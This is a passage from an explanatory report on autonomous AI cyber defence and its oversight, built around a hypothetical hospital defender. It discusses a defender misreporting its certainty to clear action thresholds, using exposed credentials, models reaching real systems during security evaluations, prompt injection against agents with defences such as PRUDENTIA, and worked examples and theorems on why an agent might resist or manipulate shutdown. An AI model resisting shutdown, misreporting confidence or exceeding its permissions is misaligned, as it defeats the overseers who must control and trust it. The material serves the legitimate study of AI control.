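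Traffic logs alone are unlikely to provide such proof, because they record only what has already happened. A backup link that the laboratory uses once a year may not appear in six months of logs. Analysing the program avoids that gap. Computer scientists have shown that no general method can determine exactly what every program will do, but the hospital does not need an exact answer. If the analysis lists every call the scanner could make, plus a few that it could not, blocking everything else is still safe. The proof lasts only until the manufacturer changes the software, and it covers only harm to the scanner's own work, not whether the blocked traffic was malicious.

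Chismon thinks the problem of making autonomous defensive actions safe enough is still unsolved, and Martin reports that the NCSC wants research linked to Cyber Shield to provide some of the answers. Infosecurity Magazine writes that in late November the NCSC still expected AI and agentic defence to become the best way to deal with automated attacks, but only after the programmes had time to mature.

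### Grading the defender's authority

An operator can settle most of these questions before an attack by deciding which actions the defender may take alone and under what conditions. Lohn and colleagues recommend requiring an agent to show more capability and trustworthiness before it may make riskier decisions, possibly with levels like those for self-driving cars. Krell proposes pre-approving classes of low-risk, reversible actions, with a clear owner for each system and a tested way to restore it. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still need approval.

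A *reversible action* is one whose effects people can undo quickly and at little cost. Mistakes cost less when they can be undone sooner. Suppose the £4,000 cost of wrongly isolating a laptop comes from 40 minutes of lost work at £100 a minute. If an engineer can restore the connection in 10 minutes, the mistake costs £1,000 and the threshold falls from 14% to about 4%. But the effects may outlast the action. Reconnecting the records system takes a moment but doesn't help a patient who received the wrong drug while the records were unavailable. According to Information Security Buzz, joint guidance from the NCSC and other agencies prioritises resilience and reversibility over efficiency gains until standards and security tools improve.

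The hospital might grade its defender's authority as follows, using the thresholds from the example.

| Action | Reversibility | Reach | Certainty needed | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an alarm for the engineer | Nothing to undo | No systems | Any | Acts alone |
| Isolate an office laptop | Minutes | One user | Above 14% | Acts alone, up to five times an hour |
| Make the records system read-only for ten minutes | Minutes | All wards, in part | Above 20% | Acts alone and calls the engineer |
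| Isolate the records system | Quick to reconnect, but harm to patients may be permanent | All wards | Above 98% | Asks first |
| Wipe a computer | Only with a good backup | One user | Near certainty | Asks first |
| Change a computer outside the hospital | Outside the hospital's control | Strangers | No level is enough | Forbidden |

The defender has to get approval before isolating the records system even if it reports more than 98% certainty, because the hospital cannot check that figure. The calculation also treats each alarm separately, although one bad rule can produce hundreds of false alarms at once, as when a routine update looks like an attack on every machine that installs it. Letting the defender isolate only five laptops an hour without approval limits the cost of these mistakes to £20,000 an hour. However, if real ransomware reaches a sixth laptop within the hour, the defender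 has to wait for the engineer before isolating it.

Power grids need a similar division, with less time to decide. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on an electricity substation in which the defender has milliseconds to prevent cascading failures. Once its confidence and risk scores pass set thresholds, the defender may isolate parts of the network, reroute control traffic and block suspicious outside sources. It needs a person's authorisation to operate physical switches or change the logic of the protective relays, which disconnect equipment during a fault. The scenario is stylised, but the paper describes these restrictions as typical of current practice.

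The paper calls the difference between the speed that safety requires and the speed of human authorisation a "governance latency gap". People still exercise authority over such a defender, but beforehand, when they design it and set its limits. This makes responsibility harder to trace. An investigator trying to establish who disconnected a substation may find that no person did so at the time, and that designers, vendors, operators and owners all played some part. The hospital could reduce the problem by recording who approved each row of its table and on what evidence.

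### Actions that reach other people's networks

A defender can affect outsiders without leaving its own network. If it blocks traffic from a foreign laboratory that analyses the hospital's samples, the laboratory loses its connection too. Yazdinejad and colleagues worry that containment on one country's power grid can similarly disturb a neighbouring system before anyone has warned its operator. They examined frameworks from the G7, the OECD and the United Nations and found general principles but little guidance on how to apply them to defence at machine speed. The UN's norms, for example, concern the conduct of states, but private companies will run most of these defenders. The problem lies mostly in the future, because they regard fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage, although even a simple automatic block can interrupt a service across a border.

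"Hacking back", or breaking into the computers an attack comes from, is a harder case because attackers often work through machines they have taken over from earlier victims. The computer attacking the hospital might belong to a clinic in Denmark. The break-even formula gives a bad answer if *C* includes only the hospital's own costs. Wrongly disabling the clinic's server would cost the hospital almost nothing, so the formula would justify acting on the slightest suspicion. The clinic, which never accepted the risk, would have to repair the damage.

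Lohn and colleagues avoid this by confining their agents to the defended network and ruling out offensive action beyond it. British policy draws the same boundary. Britain's "active cyber defence" programme is purely defensive, as King's College London's *UK Active Cyber Defence* (2019) explains, and the government keeps the programme separate from its capabilities for hacking back.

The United States has been moving in the other direction. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a presidential memorandum in the summer of 2026 ordered a programme in which authorised private companies would conduct surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign cybercriminals, under federal control and oversight. The memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to reach the threshold of a use of force under international law, but it does not exclude AI agents.

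The memorandum also lets companies treat a criminal group as a legitimate target unless intelligence agencies clearly show that it is connected to a foreign government. A group may have a connection that the agencies can't prove, and a mistake could put an American company's agent into conflict with another state. Just Security warns of escalation into military confrontation, damage to bystanders, and interference with other American operations. It proposes a narrower set of targets, tests on realistic simulated networks, tamper-proof logs, and built-in controls that let operators constrain an agent or shut it down. These precautions make sense, but shutting down an agent after it has disabled the wrong server can't undo the damage.

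### What keeps a defender within its limits?

The hospital can write its table into the defender's instructions or enforce it through accounts and permissions. Instructions are easier to change, but a defender can misread or ignore them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC advises organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or an agent framework, because these can fail or be too weak for high-risk uses. DIGIT reports that the NCSC also recommends first determining how much autonomy an agent needs.

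Permissions can enforce only part of the table. The hospital wants the defender to be able to get the records system isolated once the engineer agrees, so some program must be able to isolate it. If that program is separate from the defender and acts only on the engineer's approval, the defender cannot isolate the records by itself, but its reports still influence the engineer's decision. The thresholds are even weaker safeguards, because the defender could get around a rule that allows isolation above 14% certainty by reporting 15% whenever isolation would serve its goal.

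Permissions can also have gaps that nobody has noticed. Martin writes that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A defender that searches a hospital network for weaknesses is likely to find exposed passwords too. Every scheme for grading authority relies on the defender to report such a password to its operator and not use it to do something the operator has forbidden.

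## Can people supervise a system that acts faster than they do?

The hospital's on-call engineer can refuse when the defender asks to isolate the patient records system, and can halt the defender when it acts alone. These powers help only if the engineer can recognise a bad decision in time to change it. Wiener saw that a person who can stop a machine also needs to know when to stop it. Automation can make that harder to know, even when the machine waits for an answer.

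### The ironies of automation

Industrial engineers met this problem decades before anyone proposed autonomous cyber defence. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined plants where a computer runs the process and a person watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. She pointed out that designers who distrust people automate every task they can and leave the rest to people. Operators then have to handle the hardest cases without the practice that easy ones used to provide.

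Skills fade without practice. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from the last correction. If the hospital's defender handles every infection for two years, the engineer who then has to take over may not have traced one by hand in that time. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had once run the process manually, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

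Watching for rare faults is difficult even for a skilled person. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which highly motivated people could not watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control. In the hospital, a defender might block one suspicious connection after another, and the engineer would see a quiet network while an intruder tried new routes.

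People also need time to understand a situation before they can judge it. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. If ransomware takes 30 minutes to reach the patient records, an engineer who wakes up and approves the defender's response within 10 minutes has acted in time, but may have understood little of what they approved.

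Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because the computer decides faster and weighs more factors. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, even that is an "impossible task". This last point applies less to the hospital, which wants a defender mainly for its speed. An engineer with an hour to study an alarm may judge it better than the defender does, so reviewing it the next morning can be worthwhile even if reviewing it during the attack is not.

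### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. A Patriot battery uses radar and computers to identify incoming aircraft and missiles, and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Raytheon, the manufacturer, described the system as having automated operations with a human override. Patriot was automated because its targets move so fast that involving a person makes a successful interception less likely, which is similar to the case for an autonomous defender.

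The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the coded "friend or foe" query that allied aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without any warning to the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

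The crew had a minute, which is a long time for a computer, but they had little to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air traffic. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the crew could not have known that waiting was safe, because the symbol might have been a real anti-radiation missile.

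Less is public about the F/A-18 incident. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, says one aircraft was misidentified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been mistaken for a ballistic missile. The two incidents killed three people, two of them in the Tornado, so one must have died in the F/A-18.

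Investigators disagreed about what to emphasise. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed their procedures. The British board also thought the transponder had failed, but listed seven other contributory factors, including criteria much too broad for the missiles Iraq was known to have, weak rules of engagement, and the battery's isolation. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot shootings as one of four cases in an argument about an earlier stage, how armed forces buy and develop software. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, has also written about the shootings, and the introduction to his account in CNAS's *Patriot Wars* describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

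The Defense Science Board partly blamed a mismatch between the system and the war. Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, which justify a largely automatic procedure. In 30 days, its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two wrongful shootings are very few for 41,000 flights, but far too many for nine correct engagements. A hospital defender has the same problem when harmless events far outnumber attacks, because even a low error rate per event can lead to too many mistakes for each attack stopped.

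The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, better identification, and a better shared picture of the airspace. Better identification and a shared picture matter as much as control, because a crew with more control might still have fired if the screen had shown the same symbol. The crew would also have needed practice. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported an Army briefing's finding that officers had trained for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge would have expected this loss of skill, though here the Army's training priorities caused it at least as much as the automation did.

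In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) concludes from the Tornado case that operators need another way to identify an aircraft when the main one fails. Network operators also need a backup way to check what is happening, which for the hospital might be a telephone call to the ward or a monitoring tool that does not share the defender's data.

### Do reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

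*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system reports or recommends. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes from a case study in aviation that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots. The general who commissioned the Army Research Laboratory's review of the Patriot shootings suspected "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. This was his concern when he requested the review, not one of its findings.

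Modern AI agents give people many more proposals to judge. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. When an ordinary agent needed permission for every action that could have consequences, it asked about three times per completed task on GitLab, where a task could be as small as posting a comment. Frequent requests can cause *confirmation fatigue*, where people start approving without thinking. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on this from 2011 and 2016, before such agents existed. They did not test for it themselves, because they assumed that a person approves legitimate actions and stops malicious ones.

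The hospital can't judge how well its engineers review proposals from how often they approve them. Suppose its defender makes 100 proposals, of which five are wrong. An engineer who catches every error approves 95, but so does one who refuses five good proposals and lets all five errors through. To tell them apart, the hospital has to know which proposals were wrong, for instance by planting deliberate errors among the real requests. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it, so the hospital could tell its engineers that it runs such drills and keep the results out of the defender's record.

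An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that a human reviewer can be a "fiction". If reviewers repeat the system's work, the organisation loses most of the benefit of automation, but if they don't, their review adds little safety. Under pressure, reviewers end up approving actions without properly checking them, which delays the response without making it much safer.

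The article's clearest example of nominal review involves people supervising other people's work rather than an AI's. In 2025, ProPublica reported on Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans who entered changes to US government cloud systems on behalf of engineers in China, because the Pentagon restricted foreigners' access. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes they were making. The article also cites reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israeli officers using Lavender, an AI targeting system, approved targets faster than they could properly assess them. Both examples come from journalism, so they show that nominal review happens but not how common it is.

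The dilemma is real but overstated, because checking a proposal can be much easier than producing it. The engineer might need hours to confirm that a computer is infected, but only a minute to find out that a surgeon is using it. The reviewer adds most by supplying facts that the defender lacks. The article partly accepts this when it says that people catch obvious errors that AI tends to miss. So the hospital should ask its engineer "What will break if we isolate this computer?" more often than "Is the defender's diagnosis right?"

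Legally requiring human oversight does not by itself make it effective. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight provisions of the European Union's AI Act are poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Most of the Act's duties also apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and an agent may not be one of them.

### The control deficit

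*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, uses the term "control deficit" for the gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and people's means of using them responsibly. Supervision is one part of this deficit, which the paper divides into four dimensions.

- *Technical limits and vulnerabilities.* Many defensive agents learn in simulators that show them the whole network, whereas a real defender has partial, noisy and delayed information. An agent trained on one network may need retraining for another of a different size. Attackers can also manipulate agents built on language models.
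- *Lack of trust.* Operators often cannot see why an agent acted, so they cannot predict what it will do next or correct it when it errs.
- *Insufficient governance.* Laws and policies assume that a person makes the decisions, and leave it unclear who answers for an agent's actions.
- *Dual use and escalation.* The advances that help defenders also help attackers, including people who previously lacked the skill to mount an attack.

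Each problem makes the others harder to solve. Organisations have little trust in unreliable agents, so they delay using them. Without experience of the agents in use, policymakers cannot write good rules. Meanwhile, attackers adopt the technology, which pressures defenders to deploy agents before their faults are fixed.

Dotterrer and colleagues based this account on weekly expert discussions over three months, so it is a reasoned interpretation, not a measured result. Part of its urgency comes from a September 2025 attack, carried out using Anthropic's model Claude, that they describe as the first documented autonomous cyber attack. As of July 2026, the NCSC had not seen an attack in which AI ran every stage by itself, so whether the 2025 attack counts as autonomous depends on how much human involvement the term allows.

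Their account of trust is also incomplete, because it treats the danger mainly as too little trust. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to trust their system too much. Organisations that doubt an agent may also deploy it anyway, with a reviewer who approves nearly everything. The hospital needs its trust in the defender to match the defender's reliability for each kind of action. Explanations can help with this, especially if the agent also reports how confident it is. But an engineer with ten minutes can read only a short explanation, and Dotterrer and colleagues note that too much explanation overloads people in high-risk work.

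They also say that the defender loses its speed if a person must verify every action, but that errors accumulate unseen if people verify too rarely. They leave open how often people should verify actions.

### Supervision through rules set in advance

Under a graded scheme of authority, like the hospital's table, people set rules in advance instead of supervising each action. Bainbridge accepted that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. The Cipher Brief article similarly proposes that designers slow the system or narrow its task until a person can really review it, or else admit that it is autonomous and design the controls and lines of responsibility accordingly.

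The Tornado case also shows a risk of this approach. The Patriot crew followed rules that other people had written in advance, and the board of inquiry found those rules inadequate. Any other battery that followed them could have made the same mistake.

Still, people can spend weeks examining a rule, while the crew had only a minute to decide. An exercise in which an aircraft flew home with a broken transponder might have exposed the weakness in Patriot's criteria. The hospital could replay last month's software updates and see how many computers a new rule would have isolated. But a test helps only if somebody acts on the result. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and nobody had properly fixed it.

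Rules also have to hold when the agent misreads its situation or an attacker deceives it. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, PRUDENTIA, to work under rules that a separate program enforces. Their main concern is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Their method, *information-flow control*, labels each piece of data. In its simplest form, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. Before the agent takes a consequential action, the program checks the labels. If untrusted text could have influenced the decision, the program blocks the action unless a person approves it.

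Suppose an agent at the hospital receives an email asking it to forward a patient list. If the model that plans the agent's actions has read the email, its later decisions count as untrusted, and the agent needs approval to send anything. Alternatively, the agent can store the email under a name, such as "message 1", and pass it to other tools without the planning model reading it. Hidden instructions then cannot influence the plan, so the protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

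Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much such an agent relies on people. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks it completes. *TCR@k*, short for task completion rate, is the share of all tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / (all tasks attempted)

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It completes four without approval, three with one approval each and two with four approvals each, and fails at one. Its load is 3 + 8 = 11. Its TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 70% and TCR@4 is 90%. The load can mislead without the completion rate, because an agent that fails at the difficult tasks needs fewer approvals.

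They tested four designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The results with OpenAI's o3-mini as the underlying model were as follows.

| Design | When it asks a person | Total approvals | Completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | Before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with data labels | Only when an action breaks a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
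| FIDES, an earlier design | The same, but it can keep untrusted text hidden from the planner | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | The same, but it knows the rules and plans around them | About 17 | 59.1% |

The totals are averages over five runs. Adding labels alone removed a third of the approvals without reducing the number of tasks completed. PRUDENTIA's advantage over FIDES was larger with another model, o4-mini. It needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%). On the simulated websites, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded, while attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site.

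PRUDENTIA asks people fewer questions partly because it can ask them to endorse a whole email at once. If a trustworthy email contains ten jobs, PRUDENTIA can ask once, where another agent would ask about each job. This suits a busy engineer, but a person who wrongly endorses the email makes ten actions possible and loses ten later chances to notice the mistake. Kolluri and colleagues did not measure whether people judge one large request better than ten small ones.

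A network defender would probably gain less than these figures suggest, because it usually needs to read untrusted text to choose its next action. PRUDENTIA reached zero approvals on tasks where the agent did not need to do this, such as posting a comment. Dotterrer and colleagues describe a guideline, the "Agents Rule of Two", which advises against giving one agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions all at once, but the hospital's defender needs all three.

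The hospital could have one model read the suspicious email, with no power to act and only two possible answers, "malicious" or "harmless". A separate program would then apply the hospital's rules, including its limit on how many laptops the defender may isolate in an hour. An attacker might still trick the first model into giving the wrong answer, but could not use the email to order some new action. Limiting the answers would not correct mistakes the model makes without being tricked. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can replace human approval as a protection against prompt injection, but not against a model that misunderstands its task. A defender could therefore pass every check and still disconnect the wrong ward.

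## Why might a capable defender resist being stopped?

Several researchers argue that capable agents will often have a reason to avoid being stopped, even if nobody gave them a wish to survive, because an agent that is off can do little for its goal. A defender that foresaw a stop order and acted to avoid it would be a different problem from one that disconnected the wrong ward by mistake, which may well halt when an engineer tells it to.

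### The argument from instrumental goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) claimed that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. He later summarized the core reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) reports that roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers that they can always unplug a machine, but a robot that ranks futures by how much chess it wins will rank being unplugged near the bottom.

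The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, because these help achieve almost any final goal. He also defended the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a hospital can't assume that a more intelligent defender will have better goals.

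Suppose the hospital's defender has the goal of keeping the network uncompromised, measured by the hours in which no intruder controls a machine. The engineer plans to switch the defender off for six hours of maintenance. If the defender predicts that an intruder will get in during those hours, delaying the maintenance serves its goal.

This goal concerns the network rather than the defender itself, so the defender loses nothing by stopping if an equally good backup takes over. It has a reason to resist if it expects the backup to do worse, or if its designers reward it only for the attacks it blocks itself. A scoring rule that deducts a point for every compromised machine it finds and awards nothing for clean ones could even make it seek shutdown, because it would score highest when turned off.

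The same reasoning applies to other kinds of correction. Suppose the hospital wants to change the defender's goal from keeping intruders out to keeping the wards running. The change is worse by the standard of the old goal, so the defender has a reason to avoid it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis on agents with randomly chosen desires, and found a bias towards preserving those desires. But a bias is weaker than a rule that almost every agent would follow, and the informal argument doesn't establish when an agent will act on such a reason.

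### Thornley's first theorem

Thornley makes the conditions exact. In his model, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Each choice changes only the probability that somebody presses the button. The First Theorem assumes six things about the agent:

1. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on which other prospects are available.
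2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it expects to follow.
3. It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button. If two histories differ only in that, it is indifferent between them.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, shifting probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
5. Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
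6. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

If such an agent prefers what it expects from running to what it expects from shutdown, it will reliably try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button. If it prefers shutdown, it will reliably try to cause them to press it. The proof treats each action as a gamble between running and shutting down. Because the agent is indifferent to manipulation itself, the gambles differ only in their odds, and it chooses the action most likely to lead to the outcome it prefers.

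A defender's motive to resist can be strong. Suppose the hospital's defender values running at 100 and being shut down at 20, and there is a 50% chance that the engineer will stop it.

- If it does nothing, its expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60.
- If it cuts the chance of shutdown to 10%, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92.

Influencing the engineer's decision reduces the chance of shutdown by 0.4, and running is worth 80 more to the defender than stopping, so the defender gains 0.4 × 80 = 32. It will therefore give up as much as 32 in value to influence the decision, perhaps by using computing time it would otherwise have used to look for intruders.

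Thornley's theorem requires only a ranking of outcomes, not these numbers. In its setting, manipulation has no downside for the defender, so even the slightest preference for running is enough to motivate it. In practice, a defender that valued running at 25 would gain only 0.4 × 5 = 2 from interfering, and would leave the engineer alone if interfering also lowered its payoff by 3.

### Why useful agents care when they stop

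The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. It adds the assumption that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts, but the reasoning also applies to a defender that blocks attacks. Suppose the defender can block zero to five attacks, whether it stops early or late. To be useful, it must prefer blocking more attacks when the stopping time is the same. If it is indifferent between blocking three attacks and stopping early and blocking three and stopping late, it must prefer blocking four and stopping late to both. Each early outcome can therefore tie with at most one late outcome. There are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late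 one, and at most six of them can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the defender prefers one outcome to the other, so it has a preference about when it stops.

According to the Third Theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. Time spent on the shutdown button is time the agent can't spend on its goal, but a useful agent has to be patient enough to give up something now for a larger benefit later. If the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it will give up all 50 of today's facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101.

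Suppose a defender produces 10 units of value a day and expects the engineer to switch it off permanently tomorrow. If it values each day at half the day before, the days after today are worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, or 10 units in total. If it values each day at 90% of the day before, they are worth 90 units, and at 99% they are worth 990. Each total is the most value it would give up today to stay on.

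Thornley considers making agents impatient, but this would work badly for a network defender. In the Irish case, the ransomware attack came about eight weeks after someone opened the malicious file. A defender that valued each day half as much as the day before would give almost no weight to damage eight weeks away, so it would have little reason to pursue the intruder. *The Law of Stop* (2026), which examines how law might govern the interruption of AI agents, also takes the theorems to show that the properties making an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the shutdown button.

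### Agents that maximise a single reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, approaches the problem through reward, the number that a learning system tries to increase. He restates corrigibility as five requirements, which amount to the shutdown problem plus the demand that any agent it creates be corrigible too. He then argues that no single reward can secure all five in every environment with these features:

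- The agent can switch itself off, after which its reward is zero forever.
- It can tamper with its reward, fixing all future rewards at a constant more than twice as large as any genuine one.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

An example of the last feature is the agent Lohn and colleagues imagined, which keeps systems free of malware by turning them all off.

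The proof compares the total reward the agent expects from each option. Switching off gives zero, so the agent does better by continuing whenever it expects a positive total. Tampering with the reward gives a higher total than any genuine work. Suppose the largest genuine reward is 10 an hour, tampering fixes the reward at 21 an hour, and each hour counts for 90% as much as the one before. Genuine work can then total at most 100, while tampering totals 210. Nayebi also constructs a case in which the agent passes through a catastrophic state because that is the only way to reach a valuable resource. This case works only if the agent can't tamper, since tampering would give twice as much reward as the resource.

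This result depends more on its premises than the word "impossibility" suggests. It rules out a single reward that works in every environment in the class, but a particular hospital might prevent its defender from tampering with the reward at all. The agent avoids shutdown because shutdown earns zero reward, and raising that reward enough would make the agent seek shutdown instead. The proof also assumes that the agent chooses whether to switch off, so it shows that the agent won't do so voluntarily, but not that it will resist an engineer who cuts the power. Nayebi's remedy is to keep several rewards separate and rank the safety ones first.

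### What capability adds

None of these theorems requires a very intelligent agent. They explain why an agent might have a motive to resist being stopped, but to act on that motive, it must also be able to foresee a stop order and affect it. The agent in Thornley's model can do both, because it thinks at least one step ahead and can change the odds of a stop order. MuZero, the game-playing program, can't foresee a stop order or affect one.

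In the invented case, the defender's gain from resisting depends on how far it can reduce the chance of shutdown. If it can only cut the chance from 50% to 45%, its gain falls from 32 to 0.05 × 80 = 4, and a small drawback is enough to deter it. A more capable defender may find a way to cut the chance further or with fewer drawbacks, but access has the same effect without any extra intelligence. For example, a mediocre defender that controls the engineer's account may be better able to prevent shutdown than a brilliant one that can only read logs.

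Greater capability can also strengthen the motive to resist. If a better defender expects to achieve more by running, it may value running at 180 instead of 100. Cutting the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10% would then gain it 0.4 × 160 = 64. But a more capable system may also better understand why its operator wants it to stop. Much of the philosopher David Thorstad's criticism is about what that understanding would change.

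### Does a useful means become a pursued one?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad objects that the informal argument conflates the claim that self-preservation would help agents reach many goals with the claim that agents will therefore pursue it. Thorstad notes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

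An agent with several goals needs a way to weigh them. Suppose the hospital's defender also values doing what its operator wants, and counts interfering with a stop order as a loss of 50. Interfering would gain it only 32 for network security, so it doesn't interfere with the engineer. We can't predict what a defender will do from the fact that staying on serves one of its goals unless we also know its other goals and their weights.

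*Rational agents have universal drives* allows for exceptions, because Omohundro describes the drives as tendencies that agents act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers will reliably produce something that contradicts the drives strongly enough. A penalty of 50 outweighs a gain of 32, but not the 990 that a patient defender stands to gain.

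Developers may reward the wrong thing, or an agent may learn a goal that fits its training but goes wrong elsewhere. Thorstad discusses an agent trained to open chests with keys, which also learned to collect keys. Where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. He considers such errors less likely in language models, which have learned from text on almost every subject and understand instructions well. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

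This is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, but weaker evidence about what a model will do when it has tools and an unfinished task, because a system can describe the right action and not take it. Still, Thorstad is right that failures of very simple agents reveal little about systems that can recognise the failure when someone describes it.

Thorstad mainly challenges the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown during a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Such a catastrophe would set back most goals, so this claim needs much stronger assumptions than a claim about ordinary resistance. He expects little dispute over the weaker claim that, without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will resist shutdown in some situations. That weaker claim is serious enough for the hospital, even though a defender that delays a stop order for ten minutes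 threatens nothing on the scale of extinction.

### What does a stop order change?

Thorstad objects that Thornley's First Theorem covers only an agent's unconditional preferences, because nobody in the model has asked the agent to shut down. He illustrates the distinction with a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog has an *unconditional* preference to eat it, but drops it when Thorstad says so, because its preference *conditional* on the order is to drop it. Thorstad adds a step at the start of the model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that this request can affect the agent in two ways.

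A stop order can change what the defender believes. Suppose the defender still values shutdown at 20, and values running at 100 if it is working properly but at −100 if it has a fault that is harming patients. At first it thinks a fault is very unlikely. If the stop order raises the probability of a fault to 60%, running is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so the defender now prefers shutdown. It does so whenever the probability is above 40%. All six of Thornley's assumptions can still hold here, but the theorem now predicts that the defender will help bring about its own shutdown.

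The agent may also value respect for people's wishes. If so, it won't be indifferent between a history in which it obeyed an order and one in which it evaded it. This violates Thornley's third assumption, so the theorem no longer applies.

Thorstad acknowledges that someone defending the theorem could reply that agents will badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, but he thinks this claim would need a separate argument. Thornley argues that it is hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad responds that an agent can fall short of that without ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe.

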